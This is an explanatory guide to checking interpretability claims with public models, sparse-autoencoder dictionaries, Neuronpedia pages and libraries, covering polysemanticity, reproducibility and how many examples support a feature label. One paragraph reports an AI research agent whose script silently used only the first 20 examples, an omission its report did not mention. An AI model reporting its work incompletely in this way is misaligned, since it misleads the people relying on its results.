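# Checking neural network interpretability claims with public models and interactive tools

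## Why readers need more than the figures in an interpretability paper

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's output by working out what the network's internal parts respond to and do. A network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody specifies what each part is for, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They usually publish their findings in a paper with figures, such as a picture of what one part responds to or a diagram of a few parts and their connections. Some research groups also publish the models, catalogues of their internal parts, and web pages where anyone can look up parts that the paper doesn't discuss. Readers can use these to check a claim instead of relying on the figures alone.

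### Neurons, features and circuits

Researchers developed much of the field's vocabulary while studying InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2014. A neuron is a single computing unit that produces a number, called its activation, at each position in a photograph. For example, neuron 447 in layer 4c has a high activation where the photograph shows a car. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer of neurons produces.

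A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. In the simplest case, each feature has its own neuron, but often it does not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and calls such neurons polysemantic. A feature without its own neuron may correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

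Language models have the same trouble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To pull such mixtures apart they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the model's 512 neurons. The SAE rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

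x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, written as a list of 512 numbers, that represents one feature. Each f(x) is that feature's activation on the input, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the sum and large values of f. The second penalty pushes most values of f to zero, so that a few features account for any one input. Korean text, for example, may then get its own feature. The full set of features that one SAE learns is its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons and focused on one with 4,096. The researchers choose the size, so a count of features describes the dictionary at least as much as it describes the model.

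Weights connect the neurons of one layer to those of the next. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly activity in one neuron raises or lowers activity in another. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. For example, a wheel detector and a window detector that both feed a car detector would form a small circuit.

Papers on image models rely mostly on two kinds of picture, feature visualisations and top examples. To make a feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until the image activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. To find top examples, a program runs a large collection of real images through the network and keeps those that activate the neuron most. Top examples can also be passages of text. Neuroscope, a database that *DeepDecipher* (2023) draws on, holds the 20 passages that most activate each neuron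 of a language model. Each passage is 1,024 tokens (word pieces) long.

### A page for every neuron

A paper has room for perhaps a dozen neurons, and researchers tend to pick clear ones because they explain the idea best. This makes it hard for readers to guess what the rest look like. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well" after a systematic effort on that one network. Coverage was about 80% in the early layers, so it must have been below the 30% average in the later layers, where the car and dog detectors are. Figures showing only clear neurons from those later layers could be accurate and still give the wrong idea of the network. The scale has grown since then, and dictionaries for larger language models contain millions of features.

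OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website launched in April 2020, addressed this for vision models. It covered eight networks that researchers often study (the announcement also gives the number as nine) and gave every neuron in their significant layers a page with its own link. According to Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope*, a page could show the neuron's feature visualisation, its top examples from the training images, and its response to artificial test patterns.

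OpenAI's announcement includes an example of the kind of claim the site was meant to help readers check. A researcher might propose that 4c:447 in InceptionV1 is a car detector, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Each number links to that neuron's page, so readers can see whether the images for 4c:447 are all cars or include buses and trains, whether 4b:373 prefers wheels or responds to any dark circle, and whether the windows for 4b:237 belong to cars or houses. If the images do not fit the names, readers will have reason to doubt the proposal within a minute or so.

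The pictures cannot confirm the word "builds". Two neurons in layer 4b may respond to wheels and windows without contributing much to 4c:447, and finding out requires looking at the weights. Olah and colleagues examined them and report that the car neuron is excited by windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and by wheels at the bottom, which is how cars are usually arranged. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, show the same layout in a picture of a car neuron's incoming weights. They also concede that they generally inspect only the largest weights and do not know how much of the explanation lies in the long tail of small ones.

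OpenAI gave three reasons for the site. The first was speed. Anyone could already make these visualisations with free software, but the work was tedious, and having them ready cut the time to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. The team credited this quick feedback with the discovery of unexpected neurons, such as detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture. The second reason was that a link lets other people examine a claim at once and identifies the neuron and model involved, which was useful because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. The third was that visualising a whole network can take hundreds of hours of graphics processor time, which a student or an outside critic may not have. The site's own text, quoted in The Next Web (2020), described its main value as providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison of models.

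With Microscope, the author no longer chooses which neurons readers can see. A rule selects the examples for each neuron, always taking those that activate it most strongly. This is fairer than picking examples by hand, but readers still see only extreme cases.

In 2020 the online journal Distill began a companion series to the site, called the Circuits thread. The series took the view that the natural unit of publication for this work is a short article about one circuit or one small family of features, a much smaller topic than a machine-learning paper normally has. A narrow claim about a numbered neuron, with a link to the neuron's page on the site, is about as easy to check as any claim in this field. Distill also invited experts in adjacent fields to write critical commentary that would appear between the articles, coordinated the work in an open chat channel, and took corrections through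 a public issue tracker. It labelled the content early-stage exploratory research, and the editors acknowledged that the format might turn out to be terrible.

Language model researchers also adopted this practice. Bricken and colleagues put pages online for every feature in 90 dictionaries, and the public website Neuronpedia now hosts such pages for many models.

### What "car detector" can mean

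Someone who calls 4c:447 a car detector may be claiming that it responds to cars, that it responds only to cars, or that the network uses it to recognise cars. A figure can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

Top examples are reasonable evidence that a neuron responds to cars, but the description can still be inaccurate. In Olah's talk, the top examples for neuron 4b:409 are photographs of dogs' heads. The neuron could detect dogs' heads, but a detector for snouts, or for a kind of fur that grows only on heads, would have the same top examples. Olah turned to the feature visualisation, which combines snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, and concluded that "dog head" was about right.

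Researchers disagree about how much a visualisation shows about a neuron. Olah and colleagues argue that it establishes a causal link, because the program put everything in the image there to raise the activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a network built to contain a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. Manipulating the visualisations of every neuron in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 was manipulated this way, so the paper's test on ordinary networks is more relevant. In that test, visualisations and natural images activated largely different neurons in the layers leading to the target neuron. The causal argument still holds in a weaker form, that a visualisation shows something that can strongly activate the neuron,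 though this may not be what activates it in a photograph.

The claim that a neuron responds to nothing else is much harder to support, because it concerns all the inputs that are not in the figure. A figure showing only the cats for 4e:55 would have made it look like a convincing cat detector. The choice of dataset can also hide a neuron's other meanings. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT. They were questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, and descriptions of events on particular dates when they came from Wikipedia. Either set alone would have made a persuasive figure. Even for their best-studied case, neurons that respond to curves, Olah and colleagues offer seven separate lines of evidence and still do not rule out a rare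 second trigger. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) splits "detects curves" into four claims, one of which is that the neurons respond only to curves. Second meanings also make circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are 25 possible connections to untangle behind a single weight.

The remaining claim is that the network uses the neuron. A neuron could track cars perfectly without affecting the network's answer, and no collection of images that activate it would reveal this. Testing the claim requires looking at later layers or, better, changing the network and seeing what happens. Olah reports such a test in his talk: when the detector for right-facing heads and necks was removed, the network misclassified animals that faced right. For the car neuron, Olah and colleagues found that the next layer has no car detector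 of its own and spreads the information over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers therefore do receive the information, but only removing 4c:447 would show whether the network would start to miss cars without it.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Checking someone else's study can mean several things, and researchers disagree about what to call them. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes how some researchers use "reproducibility" for rerunning the original code and data and "replicability" for getting similar findings with new data, while others reverse the two terms. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, follows the first usage. Under its definitions, as described in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Augmentation on Predictive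 Model Performance* (2024), another team reproduces a result with the original authors' materials and replicates it with different ones. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) likewise associates replication with a different team writing its own code.

In that usage, reproducing the car-detector finding means downloading the same InceptionV1, running the same code on the same images and checking whether the same cars rank highest. Replicating it means testing the same claim with independently written code, photographs from another source, or an InceptionV1 trained from scratch. Testing generalisation means checking whether the claim holds for a different model, for instance whether a network of another design also has a car detector built from wheels and windows.

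Attempts to reproduce interpretability results often fail. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had human experts and an automated evaluator check 30 interpretability projects, ten written by people and twenty by AI research agents. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. A missing software package could count as a failure, and one bad run out of three was enough, so the figure does not mean that 90% of the findings are false. But some of the gaps were serious. One human-written project had published results on attacks against its method, and the code for those attacks was missing. A version of the evaluator that could read only the written report agreed with the experts far less often than the version that could run the code.

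One case from the same study shows how replication can reveal problems that reproduction misses. An AI agent had reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72 by following the written description of the method. The agent's script had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Rerunning the script unchanged would presumably have returned 0.66 again and left the omission unnoticed.

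To test whether a finding generalises, researchers must decide what would count as the same finding in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a component's number within its layer is arbitrary, even between two models with the same design and training data. Trott is writing about attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, but the point applies to neurons too. In a newly trained InceptionV1, neuron 4c:447 could respond to something other than cars. The finding might still carry over in function (some neuron responds to cars), in rough depth in the network, or in connections to wheel and window detectors in earlier layers, and a claim can hold in one of these respects but fail in another. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four vision models of different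 designs, but called the evidence anecdotal.

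## Finding out what was released and what it allows a reader to check

Before testing a claim about a neuron or feature, a reader needs to know what the researchers released. This can range from the paper alone to everything, including the model's training text. The table below lists five levels of access.

| What is public | What a reader can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Static figures | Whether the cases shown fit the claim | Every case not shown |
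| Browsable feature pages | Whether more examples of the same feature fit, and what the features missing from the paper look like | Inputs that the site did not sample |
| Hosted testing of new inputs | Whether the feature responds to text that the reader writes and, on some sites, whether steering with it changes the output | Very large samples, and experiments that the site does not offer |
| Downloadable weights and dictionaries | Any input in any quantity, any change to the activations, and how much of the activations the dictionary fails to capture | Where the feature came from, and whether it would appear in another training run |
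| Training data, checkpoints and several seeds | When the feature appeared during training, which training text activates it, and whether other runs produce it | Models whose developers keep them closed |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much a result depends on chance.

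Some releases skip a row of this table. In mid-2026, Neuronpedia's *Gemma 4 SAEs* page let visitors browse features of Google's Gemma 4 31B model, but the site had not enabled testing on new text. Anyone with suitable hardware could still download the dictionaries and run those tests themselves. Diagrams shown in the same viewer can also differ in what they let a reader check. Neuronpedia shows diagrams of the internal steps of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, in the same viewer as Anthropic's published diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader can regenerate the Gemma diagrams with different prompts but can only view the Claude ones, because Anthropic has not released that model's weights.

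### Models with public weights

InceptionV1 is still the obvious vision model to start with, because so many published claims concern its neurons. Its weights are public and researchers can obtain the ImageNet photographs, so they can run the car detector 4c:447 on more than a million images. They need the same weights that the published claims describe. Torchvision, a standard collection of vision models, includes a nearly identical network called GoogLeNet, but it was trained separately, so its neuron numbers do not match the published ones.

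Among language models, Pythia and OLMo come with the most material. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the original Pythia suite in 2023 as 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (learned numbers). Each has 154 public checkpoints, and EleutherAI also published the training text and the order in which the models were trained on it. A reader who finds a feature in the finished model can look for it in earlier checkpoints and search the training text for passages that activate it. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series, unlike most models with public weights, also comes with its full training data, training process and checkpoints.

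The models with the best-documented training are among those with the fewest dictionaries. The only Pythia model on Neuronpedia's home page is the 70-million-parameter one, and Olmo 3 has only two listed dictionary releases, one for the 7B model and one for the 32B. The Gemma models have hundreds of dictionaries, but Google has not published the text the models were trained on. Someone choosing a model often has to decide whether documented training or a wide choice of dictionaries matters more for the claim they want to check.

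### Collections of dictionaries

Using a dictionary is cheap compared with training one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, gave the cost of training a comprehensive set as the reason why research applications outside industry were limited. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore released hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2. Several larger or newer collections have followed:

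| Collection | Released | Models | Contents | Text used to train the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 SAEs, with 32K or 128K features each | Public (SlimPajama) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders on every layer, from 16K to 1M features | Internal, plus public chat prompts |
| Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | An SAE on every layer at two settings, from 32K to 128K features | Internal |
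| Gemma 4 SAEs | May 2026 | Gemma 4, including E4B and 31B | SAEs on selected layers | Public (the Pile) |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | June 2026 | Chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | SAEs at three places in a layer | Public (FineWeb-Edu) |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the second collection as, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that every layer of every model has SAEs at three places: the output of the attention heads, that of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Every layer also has transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict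 the MLP's output from its input. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once. Each dictionary made for a base model, which has learned only to continue text, has a counterpart adapted to the chat version.

McDougall and colleagues also trained dictionaries with extra random seeds at four layers of each model, using one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. A reader can use these to check whether a feature reappears when only the dictionary's seed changes, but not whether a second Gemma 3 trained from scratch would have the same feature, since there is only one Gemma 3 of each size.

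The last column of the table shows whether anyone can reproduce a dictionary as well as use it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training text of both Gemma collections and Qwen-Scope as proprietary, and gives reproducibility as one reason for training new Qwen3 dictionaries on public text. Without the proprietary text, an outsider can replicate the work by training a similar dictionary on other text, but cannot rerun the original training.

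Even when a dictionary's weights are public, a reader who lacks instructions may skip a preprocessing step and get incorrect feature activations. The Qwen team at Alibaba report in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) that they filtered out extremely large activations before training, mostly at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that they did not specify the threshold. In the same study, activations from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, had to be recentred and rescaled before being passed to OpenAI's dictionaries, whereas the Gemma and Llama dictionaries needed only the removal of start, end and padding tokens.

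The dictionaries for Gemma 4 come from outside Google DeepMind, whose *Gemma Scope* page still described tools for Gemma 3 in July 2026. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, made the collection in the table. *gemma-loupe*, a community release, covers all 35 layers of the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, with 49,152 features per layer and top examples for every feature. A complete set like this helps readers check claims about which layer a feature first appears in, which they can't settle with a collection covering three or four layers.

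### What Neuronpedia hosts

Most readers will meet these dictionaries through Neuronpedia, which began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). The site now lists about 40 models, including several Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, and holds more than five terabytes of data. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* counts 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The number of dictionary features is less clear. The home page advertises a search of 50 million features, but Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, put Gemma Scope 2 alone at more than 64 million, so either the search omits some features or the advertised figure is out of date.

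Not every tool works for every model on the list. In May 2026 Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page let visitors browse a Qwen-Scope dictionary but not test it on new text. For Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia offers testing through an API, where a reader's own program sends the text and gets the activations back. Some features, such as number 131,024 in a dictionary for Gemma 4 31B, have no label. A missing label is easy to notice. The more likely mistake is to treat a label that a language model wrote from a handful of examples as the researchers' finding.

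The site also offers its data in bulk for larger checks. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, ask users to download files of top activations and labels instead of fetching features one at a time through the API, which limits each user's requests. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* page has such files for some SAEs, and users can request the rest. A reader can use one of these files to draw 200 features at random from a dictionary and count how many are as clear as the three in a paper's figure. Because the site's code is open, a research group can also run a private copy with its own dictionaries.

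Some of the newer tools do not rely on dictionaries. Neuronpedia has "Jacobian lenses" for 36 models, which list the concepts that a model appears to be representing at each token. It also hosts natural language autoencoders, which are models that translate activations into English sentences. Lin and Chanin warn that these can confabulate, so an explanation from one needs its own check and should not count as confirmation of an earlier claim.

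OpenAI and Neuronpedia have also released a visualiser for a weight-sparse transformer, a language model that OpenAI trained on Python code. OpenAI forced most of the model's weights to zero during training so that each neuron would have few enough connections for a reader to inspect them all. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes pages that show each MLP neuron with the residual stream channels it reads from and writes to. Negative activations are also meaningful in this model, so the pages show both the most positive and the most negative activations. One neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the built-in function "sorted".

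The visualiser covers only the MLP part of the model, so it shows only part of any circuit that also moves information between tokens. The example code also differs from ordinary Python, because Lin and colleagues removed or replaced comments and unfamiliar strings after finding that they produced top examples nobody could interpret. That is reasonable, since the model was not trained on such text, but it means that the examples show the neurons under favourable conditions. The announcement says that the work is not fully validated and advises caution before using it for research.

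Two outside researchers, Arnau MarinLlobet and Stefan Heimersheim, have used the same model for a stricter test. They pick nonzero weights at random, set each to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change across many samples. They consider a weight understood if they can write a short program that predicts when it matters. This test is possible only because the weights are available.

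### From a figure to an exact feature

To look up a feature, a reader needs to know the model, the place in the model, the dictionary and the feature's index. Each dictionary has its own numbering, so the index alone doesn't identify a feature.

The caption of a figure in *Qwen-Scope* and the accompanying discussion identify two features of Qwen3 models by id, but omit the model size, layer and dictionary a reader would need to find them. In the first example, a model receives a prompt in English and its answer drifts into Chinese. The caption attributes this to a Chinese-language feature, id 6159, and reports that suppressing the feature removes the Chinese. In the second, activating feature 36398 makes a story continue in a classical Chinese style.

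The release covers three Qwen3 models, with an SAE for every layer at each of two settings. That makes 224 dictionaries, all of which have a feature 6159. The other id, 36398, is too high for a dictionary with 32K features, which excludes the smallest model and half of the dictionaries for the largest. If both examples use the same dictionary, it must be one of the remaining 120.

A determined reader could find the right dictionary by running English and Chinese passages through the two remaining models, applying each of the 120 dictionaries, and keeping those in which feature 6159 is active on the Chinese and inactive on the English. Several may pass, since a model trained on large amounts of Chinese probably has many features for it. Repeating the suppression with those dictionaries would narrow the list. Writing to the Qwen team would be quicker, though neither approach would be necessary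 if the paper had included two more numbers.

The pages on Neuronpedia avoid this problem. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* sets out a fixed form for every page's address: the model, then the SAE, then the index. One Gemma Scope 2 feature, labelled "the concept of drift", is at gemma-3-27b-it, 16-gemmascope-2-res-262k, 141630. A reader can take this apart as follows:

- gemma-3-27b-it is the chat version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.
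- 16 is the layer and "res" is the residual stream.
- 262k is the number of features in the dictionary.
- 141630 is the feature's index.

Layer and size alone don't identify a dictionary, because Gemma Scope 2 has several of the same size at that layer, which differ in how many features are active at once. The page identifies the one it uses with a configuration line that gives the exact weights file, ending in "l0_medium". L0 is the average number of active features per token, and "medium" presumably refers to the middle of the three settings (10, 50 and 150) that McDougall and colleagues list for this layer.

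Names and numbering also differ between sources. The dictionary that Neuronpedia calls 262k appears as 256k in McDougall and colleagues' table, because they count in units of 1,024. McDougall and colleagues number layers from 0, while the table in *Qwen-Scope* starts at 1, so a reader who copies "layer 16" from one to the other will be one layer off. On Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page, the identifier under the heading is gemma-4-e4b, which belongs to a different model. The identifier is more likely to be right than the heading, since it matches the name of the dictionaries' folder.

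Confusing the base and chat versions of a model can ruin a check. The Hugging Face user atawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, applied dictionaries made for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B to the chat version and measured variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction of the activations and 0 for one no better than always guessing their average. On ordinary text the scores at the three layers were −1008, −268 and −69. Further training on the chat version's activations raised them to between 0.81 and 0.83. A dictionary produces a list of active features whichever model the activations come from, so a reader could not have detected the mismatch from that list alone.

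### What a software library adds

On a web page, a reader can run only the tests that its designers built, on the examples they sampled. Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma 2 9B feature draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature active once in a million tokens would have about three examples in that sample. With the weights and a software library, a reader can search a hundred times as much text, or limit the search to legal contracts or Korean text.

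Most of this work uses four libraries. TransformerLens loads many open language models in a common format and gives each internal position a standard name. The Gemma 2 page uses one of these names, "blocks.28.hook_resid_post", for the residual stream after layer 28. A hook is code that runs when the model reaches a given position and can record or replace the activation there. The library nnsight also lets users read and change activations. Its makers at NDIF, a US research project, run large open models on their own machines for researchers who don't have the hardware. SAELens trains dictionaries and loads released ones. Circuit-tracer produces attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how strongly each contributes to later features and to the output. Chanin and colleagues report that since January 2026 circuit-tracer has worked with any language model in the widely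 used Transformers format, once the user writes a short description of the model's layout. It still needs suitable transcoders for that model.

atawfeek's instructions for the Gemma 4 dictionaries show what a basic check involves. The reader loads the model and the dictionary, places a hook at the output of layer 21, and runs a passage of text. The hook records a list of 2,560 numbers for each token. The reader then discards the special tokens that mark the start of the text and the turns of a chat, and the dictionary converts each remaining list into activations for 65,536 features. Before looking at any of them, the reader checks that variance explained is around 0.8 and that about 100 features are active per token. Values far from these mean that something is wrong with the setup, perhaps the wrong layer or the wrong version of the model, and any conclusion about a feature would be worthless.

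The reader can then measure how often the feature is active on text of their own choosing, compare it with every other feature in the dictionary, or remove it and see how the output changes. Few feature pages allow these checks. The reader can also examine what the dictionary leaves out. If it reconstructs a passage badly, a list of its active features is an incomplete account of what the model represents there, even if each feature looks sensible.

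Libraries can also have bugs. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a comparison of outputs from Neuronpedia's engine and other tools on more than 50 models, which found several incorrect outputs in the other tools. A check that contradicts a published result is worth repeating in a second library before the reader concludes that the paper is wrong.

Whether a reader can run these checks depends on their hardware. A model with two billion parameters fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, which is more than most individuals have. Hosted tools may be the only practical way to check claims about models of that size, even though the weights are public.

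### Partial release: OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4

In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it had used an SAE to split GPT-4's activations into 16 million features. It published a paper, code and a web viewer, but not GPT-4's weights. Willison quotes a note from the viewer, "Only 65536 features available," which is about 0.4% of the 16 million. According to the same note, the examples came from the uncopyrighted version of the Pile, a public text collection, rather than from OpenAI's internal training data.

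The viewer let outsiders check whether a feature's examples fitted the paper's description, provided the feature was among the 65,536. They could also find features that weren't in the paper's figures. Willison viewed several by using a button that jumped to a random feature. The most interesting one, number 5140, seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and passing information to the Admiralty. These themes may have something in common, such as reporting to an authority, or the feature may be a mixture. Testing it on a few new sentences about each theme would help to decide, but the viewer didn't let users enter text.

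Readers could not check claims about the whole dictionary. A reader who judged 60% of the visible features to be clear could apply that figure to all 16 million only if the visible ones were a random sample, and the note does not describe how OpenAI chose them. People outside the company also could not measure how well the dictionary reconstructed GPT-4's activations, because they did not have the activations.

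Replacing the training text creates a subtler problem. Willison explains that the uncopyrighted Pile leaves out several parts of the original, including two collections of books and two of subtitles. A feature that responds mainly to film dialogue would have few good examples in the remaining text. The viewer would show the closest matches, and a reader could easily misname the feature, as with the BERT neuron whose top examples changed with the dataset. Neuronpedia's Gemma 2 page has the same weakness, since its examples come from the same public collection while the dictionary was trained on internal text. However, anyone can download that dictionary and test it on subtitles.

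Readers also could not check claims about what a GPT-4 feature does, because only OpenAI could alter a feature while the model ran. Anthropic came closer to allowing such a test in May 2024, when it let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison found that the bridge turned up in recipes and pet names, and that the model was no longer available after about 24 hours. Users could see only one feature at one strength, chosen by Anthropic. Anthropic's paper also gave precise identifiers for other features, such as 1M/847723 for sycophantic praise, but these are of limited use to readers who cannot load the model or the dictionary.

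OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, whose weights are public. Outsiders can use them to check whether the training method produces interpretable features in a small model from 2019. A good result would make the GPT-4 claims more plausible, but it could not confirm the description of any particular GPT-4 feature.

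## Judging a feature from the examples shown on its page

Most checks of a language model feature start on its Neuronpedia page, and many go no further. Feature 2936 of the dictionary 0-res-jb is good for practice because it is simple. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, trained the dictionary on GPT-2 Small and released it in February 2024. The feature is related to the word "sampling", and its page shows several kinds of evidence about how.

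### The panels of a feature page

Neuronpedia lists two labels for this feature: "words related to the action of sampling", written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "instances of the word 'sampling' and related terms", written by GPT-4o mini. Each model wrote its label from the feature's top examples, so the label summarises those examples and adds no evidence to them. Visitors can also write labels and vote on them. Some newer labels on Neuronpedia come from a method called np_acts-logits-general, and the name suggests that the labelling model also receives the list of words the feature promotes. If so, a match between such a label and that list doesn't confirm the label.

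The configuration panel helps a reader choose between the two labels. It lists the feature's location as "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre", the residual stream before the first layer. At that point the stream holds only the current token's identity and position, because GPT-2 has not yet added any information from the surrounding words. The feature therefore cannot depend on whether the text is about sampling a drum beat or sampling a population, so GPT-4o mini's label, which is about the word, is better.

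The main panel shows the top examples. They come from a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, as on the Gemma 2 page, here taken from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The dictionary also happens to have 24,576 features, so the number appears twice on the page with different meanings.

Two more lists, headed "positive logits" and "negative logits", show the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. The scores come from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every token. The page gives the ten highest and ten lowest. For feature 2936, "sampling" scores 3.87, well above "sampled" at 2.07, which is followed by fragments such as "sam" and "amples". "Rounding", "scattering" and "filtering" are just above 1. The suppressed list includes "Cancel", "compound" and the fragment "resses", all between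 −0.75 and −0.64. These tokens have no obvious theme and no score stands out, so there is probably no pattern to explain.

The calculation behind this list skips all twelve layers between the feature and the output, so a high score for "sampling" doesn't show that the feature makes GPT-2 write "sampling" next. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a direction that resembles the input embedding of "sampling" will almost automatically give "sampling" a high output score. For this feature, the list mostly repeats what the feature responds to. The list is better evidence of an effect on the output when the feature is in a late layer, but only an intervention such as steering can test that effect.

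The lists may also not match the label. Neuronpedia labels feature 90868 in a larger dictionary "terms related to sampling in data analysis or experiments". Its most promoted tokens are fragments such as "ENCIL", "EDIUM" and "IRROR", with all ten scores between 0.07 and 0.09. The label may be wrong, or the feature may have its effect through later layers that the calculation ignores. Scores this similar don't show which explanation is right, so it is best to disregard the list.

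The page for feature 2936 lists an activation density of 0.031%. The sample contains 24,576 × 128 = 3,145,728 tokens, so the feature is active on about 975 of them. This assumes that the density was computed from this sample, which isn't explicit on the page but is probably true because *SAEDashboard*, the program Decode Research wrote to produce the data for such pages, processes a set number of prompts.

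A label should account for all 975 active positions, so density is a useful check. A reader could count how often "sampling", "sampled" and "samples" occur in a similar amount of OpenWebText. If they occurred 300 times, at least 675 of the active positions would be on other tokens, and the label would describe a minority of what the feature does. The problem is clearer in a Gemma 3 feature that also promotes "sampling", "sample" and "dataset". Its density is 0.453% on a sample of 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, which is about 550,000 active positions, or one token in 220. People do not mention sampling that often, even in the chat logs that the page draws on, so the feature must respond to much more than its promoted words suggest.

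*Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the site has a box for testing new text because top examples can be misleading. For feature 2936, obvious words to try are "rounding", "scattering" and "filtering", which would show whether the feature covers other things that people do to data.

A reader who downloads the weights could test this feature on every possible input, because its activation depends only on the token and its position. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so a program can try all 51 million combinations and list every one that activates the feature. Features in later layers also depend on the preceding words, so they have far too many possible inputs to list.

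### What twenty examples can prove

Suppose a page shows 20 top examples and the word "sampling" is in all of them. Twenty is a common number of examples. Neuroscope shows 20 passages per neuron, and the eleuther_acts_top20 labelling method on Neuronpedia is named for the 20 examples it uses. For feature 2936, 20 examples would cover about 2% of the 975 active positions.

If those 20 were a random draw from the active positions, they would be fairly informative. Call the true share of exceptions p, where an exception is an active position that the label does not fit. The chance that n random cases all fit the label is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean sample unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out any p for which the chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

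p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random cases examined, all fitting | 95% upper bound on exceptions | Out of 975 active positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 252 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 136 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |

When there are no exceptions, the bound is approximately 3 divided by n for all but the smallest samples. A single exception among the 20 cases raises the bound from 13.9% to 21.6%. The cases should also come from different passages, because an article about survey methods may use "sampling" a dozen times, and those uses are not independent.

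The top examples are not a random sample, so the formula does not apply to them. If the top 20 examples fit, that shows only that 20 of the 975 positions fit. The other 955 could all be exceptions, and the page would look the same. Such a feature would be odd, but a reader who rules it out is guessing how features behave at lower activations. One of Neuronpedia's label scores, *eleuther_fuzz*, uses examples from different activation levels, so it is better evidence than the top examples alone.

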